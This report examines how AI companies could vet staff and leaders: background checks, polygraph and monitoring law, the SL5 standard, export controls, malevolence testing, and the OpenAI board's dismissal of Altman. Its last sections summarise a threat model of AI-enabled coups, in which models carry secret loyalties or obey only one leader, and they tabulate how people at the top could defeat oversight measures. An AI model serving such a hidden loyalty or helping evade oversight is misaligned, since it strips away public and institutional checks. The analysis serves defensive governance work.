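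OpenAI says that it has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source told Reuters that OpenAI had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint". Other companies have similar problems. In October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact information and basic account records.

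Companies have a reason to resist tighter controls, because researchers who can read one another's work may make faster progress and enjoy their jobs more. But when everyone routinely reads about everyone else's projects, an engineer who does so in order to steal is harder to notice. Once a company restricts a project to the 30 people who need it, the security team can ask why anyone else is requesting access.

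## Which vetting methods could be used on AI company staff?

An AI company could use many of the methods that security agencies use to vet their staff. It could investigate applicants, interview them, give them some psychological tests and monitor its own networks, though American law mostly rules out the polygraph. But a company can't search intelligence files or force a bank to hand over records, and it can usually do no more than dismiss someone who lies in an interview.

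Companies are hiring people who have done this work for governments. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma's *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026). A former Secret Service agent quoted in The Straits Times' *Help wanted* says demand exceeds the supply of experienced people. OpenAI advertised for a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). People with this background know how to run an inquiry, but a clearance doesn't let them search government files for their new employer.

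| Method | What it could find | What it would probably miss | What a government has that a company lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | False credentials, undeclared businesses, lawsuits, convictions | People with a clean past, or who turn later | Intelligence, police and travel records |
| Interview | Approaches by outsiders, conflicts of interest, answers that contradict the company's logs | A prepared liar whose story no record contradicts | Criminal penalties for lying, trained adjudicators |
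| Polygraph | Some admissions | People who stay calm or have had coaching | Legal permission to use it for screening |
| Psychological test | Some people with traits linked to misconduct | People who fake their answers or act from conviction | Rules that require the test, clinicians used to security work |
| Monitoring | Unusual copying, tampering with code, misuse of internal models | Private phones, memorised secrets, conversations | Warrants for private messages and bank records |

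### Background checks and interviews

An AI company can confirm an applicant's degrees, ask former managers about her, and search court records and company registers for a business she hasn't mentioned. Repeating the search after hiring may be more useful. In 2023, for example, a search of Chinese company records might have found the start-up that Linwei Ding was running while he worked for Google.

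The engineer could also have been meeting a foreign intelligence officer for a year without the meetings appearing in any record a company can buy. An agency might know about them from surveillance or a defector. A private employer can get the commercial and public records that US agencies search in continuous vetting, but few of the others.

Many leading AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies if an employer pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the employer has to tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign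 influence, because a company shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with a candidate.

Giving candidates a copy of the investigators' findings could show a foreign service which of its contacts the investigators had found. But the copy also lets an innocent candidate learn that the investigators have confused her with someone of the same name. California lets employers use credit reports for posts with access to trade secrets, and criminal records after a conditional job offer. Its rules therefore make secret inquiries difficult but allow fairly thorough open ones.

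Interviews would work best when the company can check the answers against its records. For example, an interviewer can ask an engineer about her recent work before showing her what the company's access logs contain, a method that did well in experiments. Each year, the company can also ask everyone with sensitive access whether anyone has offered them outside work or asked about their projects. Honest staff might mention contacts they had thought too trivial to report, but a hostile employee would say no.

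Lying on a US clearance form is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, whereas lying to an employer usually isn't a crime. Companies also lack the government's trained adjudicators, written guidelines and appeals. If the interviewer, the manager and the person who decides all work on the same small team, one person's dislike of the person being vetted could determine the outcome.

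### Polygraphs and psychological tests

Some corporate security chiefs recommend background, social and financial checks and even polygraphs, according to Huxiu. In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test. The Act also covers voice stress analysers and similar devices that produce an opinion about someone's honesty, so it would probably cover an eye-tracking test.

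The Act makes an exception for investigations of a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employer can ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to what was lost and the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect them. The employee can refuse, and the employer needs other evidence to dismiss them over a refusal or a test result. Congress thus allowed employers to use polygraphs where they have the best scientific support, in tests about a known event, and banned general screening, where the evidence is weakest. The Act also lets the federal government test employees of some defence and intelligence contractors, so AI company staff on such contracts could face a government polygraph.

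The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts some psychological tests because it treats a test designed to reveal mental disorders as a medical examination. An employer can give one to a new recruit only after offering the job, and only if everyone entering the same kind of job takes it. To test current employees, it must show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that the MMPI questionnaire was a medical examination even though the employer said it used the test to measure personality. Ordinary integrity questionnaires usually fall outside these rules.

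A company could perhaps justify testing the few people who control its model weights, but it would probably learn little about their intentions, because the relevant traits are common and the answers are easy to fake. Evaluating someone after colleagues have become worried about them has a clearer purpose, and may lead to help for that person.

### Monitoring and its legal limits

Monitoring is the method that puts a company at the least disadvantage, because the company owns the systems its staff would have to misuse. It can record who copies weights, changes training data or turns off a safeguard. Just Security recommends logging staff's questions to internal models and the models' answers, since a model can generate sensitive information that was never in any file. A company would still miss a photograph taken on a private phone or a training method that someone had memorised.

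American employers can generally monitor their own systems if they tell staff, but state laws add conditions. In California, employees have the right to know what personal data a large employer collects about them. Illinois requires written consent before an employer collects fingerprints or face scans. A California law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, so a company that used monitoring to find and punish them could face a lawsuit.

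British and European rules are stricter, which matters for Google DeepMind, based in London, and for American companies with European offices. British employers have to show that monitoring is necessary and proportionate, tell staff about it, and assess the effects of intrusive methods beforehand. The data protection regulator accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime. In 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record staff attendance, because less intrusive methods would have worked. An AI company would also have to justify a fingerprint lock on a room that holds model weights, though it could make a stronger case.

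In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania over an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. The Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him in advance about the extent of the monitoring. In Germany, an elected works council can block monitoring software until the employer reaches an agreement with it. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover software that scans written messages for anger, but data protection law still applies to such software.

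### Five hundred people, one of them hostile

Suppose an AI company identifies 500 people who can copy its weights, alter its training runs or switch off its safeguards, and one of them is hostile. The company gives them all a test with the 80 percent sensitivity and 16 percent false positive rate from the earlier polygraph example. The test flags about 80 of the 499 innocent people and probably the hostile one, so each flagged person has about a 1 percent chance of being hostile. Nobody has shown that any method a company can lawfully use for screening is this accurate, so real results would probably be worse.

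Suspending everyone flagged would remove about one in six of the people the company most depends on. A team of 12 who know how to carry out a very large training run would lose two members on average, with an 88 percent chance of losing at least one. If a tenth of the innocent people flagged resigned, the company would lose eight specialists, some of them probably to rivals. Annual testing would add to the damage. If errors were independent from year to year, 58 percent of innocent staff would fail at least once in five years. If they weren't, mostly the same 80 people would be flagged every year.

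Even so, a company can follow up 80 people. If an investigator spent 40 hours on each flagged person's access logs, business interests and travel, checking all 80 would take about 3,200 hours, or nearly two investigators' work for a year. The agency of 10,000 in the earlier example would need about 36 investigators to do the same for its 1,606 suspects. The flagged staff could keep working during the investigation, as long as nobody could move the weights alone.

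With so few people, the company might do better to skip the test and investigate everyone. At 40 hours each, investigating 500 people would take 20,000 hours, or about 11 investigators working for a year. That is a third of the number Anthropic hired for counterintelligence in 2026. The investigators would also examine the hostile person, who would have a one in five chance of passing the test. They would make mistakes too, and if they had unresolved doubts about 2 percent of the innocent people, the company would have to deal with ten such cases. But it could ask those ten people about specific facts, such as an undeclared business, instead of a bad score.

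All this depends on keeping the vetted group small and choosing it by what people can do. The same test would flag about 800 innocent people if it were used on everyone in a company of 5,000. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Competition discourages such controls. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV.

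### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the most detailed public plans for vetting AI staff. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026 and posted in May, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and government specialists. Security Level 5 is the highest level in a scheme that RAND introduced in 2024. Security at this level should withstand an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with state backing and up to $1 billion. The task force wants companies to have the option of reaching this level by 2028 or 2029.

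Under the draft, a company assigns every post one of five sensitivity levels (SenL). SenL-1 is for staff with ordinary access to company systems, and SenL-5 is for those who look after the model weights. Each level adds obligations to those of the level below it.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | What staff agree to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
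| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and referees, closer monitoring still | Two-person approval of critical operations, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for handling weights, restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire but limited to sources that private employers can lawfully use. Companies would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. That difference is small compared with the difference in access, so most of the extra protection at the highest level has to come from the interviews, the monitoring and the limits on what anyone can do alone.

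Thiergart and colleagues say the scheme is the closest private companies can feasibly get to a government clearance, but they doubt it is enough against this threat. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from government or new laws, and they ask for evidence on whether private vetting could be enough.

They also try to make the company less dependent on judging people correctly. Two people, at least one of them at SenL-5, must approve critical operations on the weights, and nobody may be alone in the secured areas. If only one of the 500 people is hostile, he has no hostile partner among them, but he may still deceive or pressure an honest colleague.

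Parts of the scheme may be hard to enforce. California law voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so the restrictions on staff after they leave might cover little more than confidentiality. The draft lists two other problems as open, which are how to monitor staff in California and Illinois and how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. No company appears to have published results from using the five levels.

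### Help from the government

The case for government help is that companies face opponents with a state's resources. The head of Strider, an intelligence firm, says big technology companies are targets "in the same way" as countries (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

In early June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and running joint exercises. The terms of any vetting partnership may not become public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* says that the White House intends to keep secret a related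 framework for government access to models before release.

The memorandum doesn't specify what help with vetting would involve. An agency could check names against intelligence records and tell the company only whether it recommends access. Just Security favours a similar arrangement, because sensitive information would stay with the government and the company would have less trouble with California's disclosure rules. It would also draw on intelligence records, which companies most lack. But an innocent engineer might lose her job over an error in a file that neither she nor her employer could see. Brian Kelley's case shows how long such an error can last, so the scheme would need an outside reviewer who could read the file and hear her answer.

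The memorandum gives companies no new legal powers. Sella Nevo, who helped develop RAND's security levels, wants the government to go further. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he proposes that CISA and the clearance agency DCSA develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access. He says this may require exceptions to employment law and cites nuclear regulation as a precedent.

Private companies run most American nuclear power plants, and federal rules already specify how they must vet staff. Before a worker can enter protected areas alone, the operator has to investigate their background, check FBI criminal records and arrange a psychological assessment. Supervisors and colleagues then have to watch for worrying behaviour, and people who are refused access can ask for a review. There is little evidence on how many saboteurs these rules stop, but they define what an employer can ask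 and what recourse a rejected worker has.

Britain divides the work differently for companies with classified contracts. Under the scheme in *IPSA Policy May 2021* (2021), government officials vet the staff a contractor sponsors, and the contractor supervises and supports them on a continuing basis. An AI company that did classified work could use a similar arrangement in either country, but only for staff who needed access to government secrets, which might exclude most of the people who can copy its model weights.

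Some experts see vetting as useful but less urgent than other measures. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. It lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI access as a priority, but not among its ten most important. Those ten include sharing threat information and building tamper-resistant hardware for model weights, which would help even if vetting failed.

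### Foreign staff and export controls

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff, according to Just Security. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but only for those two models. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

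US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Defence and chip companies comply through technology control plans, which set out who can see what, how the company screens them and how it keeps records. Just Security argues that AI companies should do the same and vet people according to the harm their access could cause. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous capabilities would also answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would go through something close to a security clearance investigation.

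On this view, companies and officials should judge people by their contacts and conduct, such as regular travel to a rival state, business interests there, or continuing dealings with its officials. US arms export rules already contain a similar test, under which nationality alone doesn't bar a person from access. That test was written for foreign companies that receive American defence technology, so applying it inside American AI companies would extend its scope.

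The companies also depend heavily on foreign researchers. Just Security cites a study that found about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It adds that a ban could send such researchers to China, their main alternative destination.

Discrimination law limits the vetting that companies can do on their own initiative. Federal law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. It also forbids them to prefer citizens over refugees or most permanent residents, unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens. Export rules don't address permanent residents' foreign ties, because they treat permanent residents like citizens. A company may need a licence to share controlled technology with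 a researcher who has just arrived on a visa, but not with a permanent resident whose brother is in the Chinese army.

### The case for exclusion

According to Mint, several Trump administration officials regard the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness in itself, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. The argument for excluding them is that even if most are loyal, a 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens to support state intelligence work, and officials can pressure their relatives in China. An American company can't check Chinese police files or learn who has visited an employee's parents. A review of contacts and conduct finds only what the employee admits or what leaves a record, and a stolen model can't be taken back.

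Governments also exclude people by nationality to protect their own secrets. US clearances normally go only to citizens. In Britain, candidates need an "acceptable nationality profile", according to *Clearance and classification*, a guide on the government's website. Supporters of exclusion can fairly ask why a company should apply a looser rule to secrets that may be worth more than many classified documents.

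How much excluding a group would reduce the danger depends on how much riskier its members are, which nobody knows for AI companies. Suppose that one of the 500 people with the most sensitive access is hostile, that 60 of the 500 are nationals of a rival state, and that each of those 60 is ten times as likely to be hostile as anyone else. The chance that the hostile person is among the 60 is then 58 percent. Excluding all 60 would more than halve the danger, but about 99 in 100 of the people excluded would be innocent. If the 60 were only 4.5 times as likely to be hostile, the ratio Herbig and Wiskoff found for naturalised citizens among American spies, the chance would be 38 percent.

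This calculation also assumes that the rival state doesn't respond. Its intelligence service could try to recruit one of the other 440, as China did with Kevin Mallory. Supporters of exclusion reply that recruiting an American takes more time and carries more risk of exposure, which is probably true. But some of the 60 might go to work for the rival state's AI companies, taking much of what they know with them.

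Excluding people is easiest to defend for the few jobs that let someone copy the model weights, because a mistake there could do the most harm and the company can most easily find someone else. It is much harder to defend for access to advanced models in general, because researchers need them to do their jobs and the company can log how they use them.

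## Can anyone assess the intentions of those in charge?

Vetting works only if someone can act on the result. An engineer who fails a check loses her access because her managers can take it away. A founder who controls most of a company's votes can replace any director who tries to take away his access. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Chief executives without such control answer to a board, but the board relies on them for much of its information about the company.

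People in charge may also be open about their aims, unlike a spy, who hides a plan that his employer would forbid. The head of an AI company may say that he wants to build machines more capable than people, and sincerely believe that this will benefit everyone, while his critics think it reckless. An interviewer could establish that he is sincere without settling whether he should have that much power.

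Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in May 2026 while testifying in his co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports him saying that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AI that was better than humans, "no matter how good their intents are." He also recalled that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, Musk replied that it might pass to his children. Even a perfect assessment of a leader's intentions would not cover those of a successor. Altman was testifying against a rival, but his argument applies to himself as well.

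### Elected leaders and defence contractors

US presidents and members of Congress see classified information without holding a clearance, though their staff need one. If an agency could refuse a clearance to an elected official, it could overrule the voters. Voters judge candidates' honesty, but they can't search bank records or question former colleagues as an investigator can.

The US military's reliability programme for nuclear weapons covers the crews who would launch the missiles but not the president, who alone can order their use. Two officers must act together to launch, and they check whether the order is authentic but not whether it is sensible. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

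The Constitution lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet suspend a president who is unable to do the job. If the president objects, two-thirds of both houses of Congress must agree to keep him out. Nobody has used this power against a president's will, and it would take far longer than a nuclear launch.

The government can vet the people who run defence contractors because it is their customer. A company that wants classified contracts needs a clearance, and its most senior manager must normally hold a personal clearance at the same level. But the government can only withhold its secrets and contracts. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that lawyers for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had advised its executives against seeking a higher clearance for him, because he would face questions about foreign contacts and drug use. He therefore lacked access to some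 of SpaceX's secret programmes, but he still ran the company.

### Fit and proper bankers

Banking regulators can prevent people from running or controlling a bank. Before someone can become a director or chief executive, the regulator has to find them "fit and proper" after examining their honesty, competence, finances and past conduct. In Britain and the European Union, it also has to approve anyone who wants to buy 10 percent or more of a bank. The assessment therefore covers controlling shareholders, whom a bank's board could not refuse.

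Britain's Financial Conduct Authority approved 6,252 of 6,780 applications for senior manager posts (92 percent) in one year, according to its report *Theme 1*. Most of the others were withdrawn rather than refused. When the European Central Bank (ECB) has doubts about a candidate, it raises them with the appointing bank during the assessment, and the candidate often withdraws before the ECB can reject them. The law firm Allen & Overy counted 12 such withdrawals in 2019, 22 in 2020 and 52 in 2021, and attributed the rise to stricter assessment. If the ECB handled about as many cases in 2021 as the 1,557 that PwC Legal gives for 2024, roughly 3 percent of candidates withdrew in 2021.

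Closer questioning seems to lead more candidates to withdraw. In Ireland in 2018, central bank staff took part in 74 assessments, and 18 candidates withdrew, typically around the time of an interview, according to The Irish Times' *Financial firms pull 18 top appointments amid Central Bank pressure*. Five had withdrawn in 2016.

These figures don't show how many of the people who withdrew were dishonest. Some may have lacked experience or had a conflict of interest. Regulators also don't appear to publish how many of the people they approve later prove unfit, so nobody can calculate a miss rate.

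Vetting failures do sometimes come to light. British regulators approved Jes Staley as chief executive of Barclays in 2015. Four years later the bank told the FCA that he had not had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, but in emails held by his previous employer he had called Epstein one of his most cherished friends. The FCA decided to ban him from senior posts in finance for approving a misleading letter, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The regulator could prove the letter was misleading without working out what Staley intended to do at Barclays, because it had a specific statement, records that contradicted it and the legal power to demand an explanation.

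Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes proposals that could soon let British firms fill some senior posts by notifying regulators instead of waiting for their approval. The firm would still have to assess the person. This could be sensible for minor posts, but at a company with a dominant founder it would leave the founder's subordinates to judge the founder's choices.

### Testing leaders for malevolence

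*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) proposes testing the character of people who may gain great power. It argues that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were all extremely cruel and manipulative, and that such people often seek power and may be good at getting it. It also argues that advanced AI could let such a person rule permanently. The paper focuses on the three dark-triad traits plus sadism, or pleasure in other people's pain.

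They admit that the historical evidence has weaknesses. Ideology and political instability might explain atrocities better than a leader's personality, and historians may find malevolent traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. But they point out that some leaders of autocratic states, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, used their power quite differently, which suggests that character can matter.

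Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who are cruel and manipulative but not impulsive. Impulsive psychopaths often end up in prison, where researchers study them. Someone with good self-control may never commit a crime or see a therapist, and knows how important it is to seem kind. A test based on prisoners may therefore work best on the kind of people who get caught, and studies of known spies have the same limitation.

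Althaus and Baumann therefore wanted "manipulation-proof" measures rather than questionnaires and interviews, which people can fake. Former colleagues might give a more accurate picture, although a charming leader may have fooled them or could bribe them. Some psychologists have designed performance tests that conceal which trait they measure, but Althaus and Baumann thought these had low validity. They saw more promise in brain scans, which might detect pleasure, or a lack of distress, when someone watches others suffer. Such scans would require major scientific progress, and researchers would still have to find successful, undiagnosed malevolent people to calibrate them.

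Rare targets are less of a problem here. Suppose 20 people lead or control the companies that build the most capable AI, and one of them is malevolent. A test with the 80 percent sensitivity and 16 percent false positive rate of the earlier polygraph example would probably flag that person, but it would also flag about three of the other 19, so about one flagged person in five would be malevolent. If dark traits were more common at the top and four of the 20 were malevolent, more than half of those flagged would be malevolent. But no existing test of malevolence is known to be this accurate against a capable person who is trying to pass.

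It is also unclear who would run the test. Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could falsely label its opponents psychopaths. Anyone who could disqualify a president or chief executive with a test score would also hold great power and need vetting. Leaders already in office have little reason to take part, but Althaus and Baumann hope candidates for powerful posts would volunteer to show they can be trusted, as people accept intrusive questions for a Top Secret clearance. They also acknowledge that some people would consider it unfair to judge anyone by innate traits instead of conduct.

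Someone with no dark traits could do great harm out of sincere conviction, and a vain or ruthless person might use power well if others could hold them to account.

Interest in the idea has continued on a small scale. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended" and says it knows of fewer good opportunities there than on its top priorities. Later posts listed on the EA Forum's page of the same name discuss how to measure malevolence and how common it is. No one appears to have published a test that a clever candidate couldn't fake.

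### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove their chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", as Fortune (2023) reported. In their statement, they accused him of hindering the board's work, not of having harmful aims.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document alleging a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, as the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*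 (2026) reports.

Helen Toner, another director, told an interviewer in 2024 that Altman had withheld information and in some cases lied outright. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, according to Fortune (2024). In remarks quoted by Gizmodo, she said Altman could always give an innocent explanation for any single incident, but after years of this the four directors who dismissed him no longer believed what he told them.

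Altman denies this. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), he testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board". He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal, calling it an "incredible betrayal".

Toner's reasoning is sound if the incidents were independent. If each of five independent incidents is twice as likely when an executive is dishonest as when he is honest, together they multiply the odds of dishonesty by 32. But if all five reflect one colleague's interpretation of events, they may count for little more than one. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that most of the screenshots in his document came from Murati. She may well have been right, but the directors had less independent evidence than the length of the document suggests.

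The board also didn't ask Altman to answer the allegations before dismissing him. Toner later explained that they kept their plan secret because they expected him to do all he could to stop it. Investigators face the same dilemma over whether to warn a suspected spy.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return and later testified that he had been trying to save the company. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

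The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the old board's statement had accurately explained the decision, which resulted from a loss of trust rather than concern about product safety or the company's finances. It criticised the old directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It concluded that they had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

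OpenAI published only a summary of the review, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman had lied. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who also lost her board seat, responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

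Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins did not settle the matter either. The jury rejected it in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

It is more practical for directors to assess a chief executive's candour than his intentions. If they can't rely on his answers, they can't supervise him, whatever his motives. They can compare what he tells them with the company's records and with what other executives say, but they need their own access to those records and need to check what they find before a crisis begins.

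### Limits that work whatever the motive

Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this check.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* summarises a report on future AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. According to the report, heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to attempt a coup using such systems. It describes three ways AI would help. A leader could use AI systems that obey only him to replace people who might refuse an order. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model that an army or government later adopts. Or a few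 people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan an attack that nobody else could detect or resist.

This forecast doesn't require evidence that any particular leader wants to seize power, and neither do the remedies proposed with it. They include rules against models helping with a coup, searches for secret loyalties, and wider access to the most capable systems. The rules protect little if a leader can have the model retrained without anyone else's agreement, so companies also have to control who can change it.

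Companies and governments already use, or have promised, several measures that limit what one person can do.

| Measure | What it makes harder | How someone at the top could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person authorisation | Copying weights or disabling safeguards alone | Appoint a loyal second person, or threaten to dismiss an honest one |
| Independent board | Staying in charge after losing the directors' trust | Control what directors learn, or use votes or staff support to replace them |
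| Outside auditor | Giving a false account of the company's controls | Choose a compliant auditor, or limit what it examines |
| Embedded evaluators | Hiding a dangerous model or a failed test | Restrict their access, or end the arrangement |
| Protected reporting | Giving staff improper orders | Influence whoever receives the reports |

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company. They may notice an unexplained training run that a visiting inspector would never hear about. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to having them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. How well this works depends largely on who selects the evaluators and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. The evaluators would also need vetting,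 because they would be insiders themselves, some with access that a foreign intelligence service would want.

Later that month six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could restrain a chief executive, but the accord is voluntary, and President Trump said he would choose the person to oversee it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also count heads of state among the people most likely to misuse AI.

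Auditors can lose their independence if they rely on the company they examine for income. In 2000 Enron, the American energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed huge debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor, though the public would then have to trust the regulator.

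Protected reporting relies on the people who would have to carry out a harmful order, who may see it long before a director does. After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. An internal hotline gives limited protection against a chief executive if the people who handle the reports work for him. Bank employees can go to an outside supervisor. According to Starling Insights' *ECB Publishes First Annual Whistleblowing Report* (2026), 63 percent of the reports made to European banking supervisors in 2025 where the type of breach was clear concerned internal governance, including doubts about whether directors were fit and proper. The supervisors can question those directors and in serious cases remove them. No American regulator appears to have a similar power over the head of an AI company.
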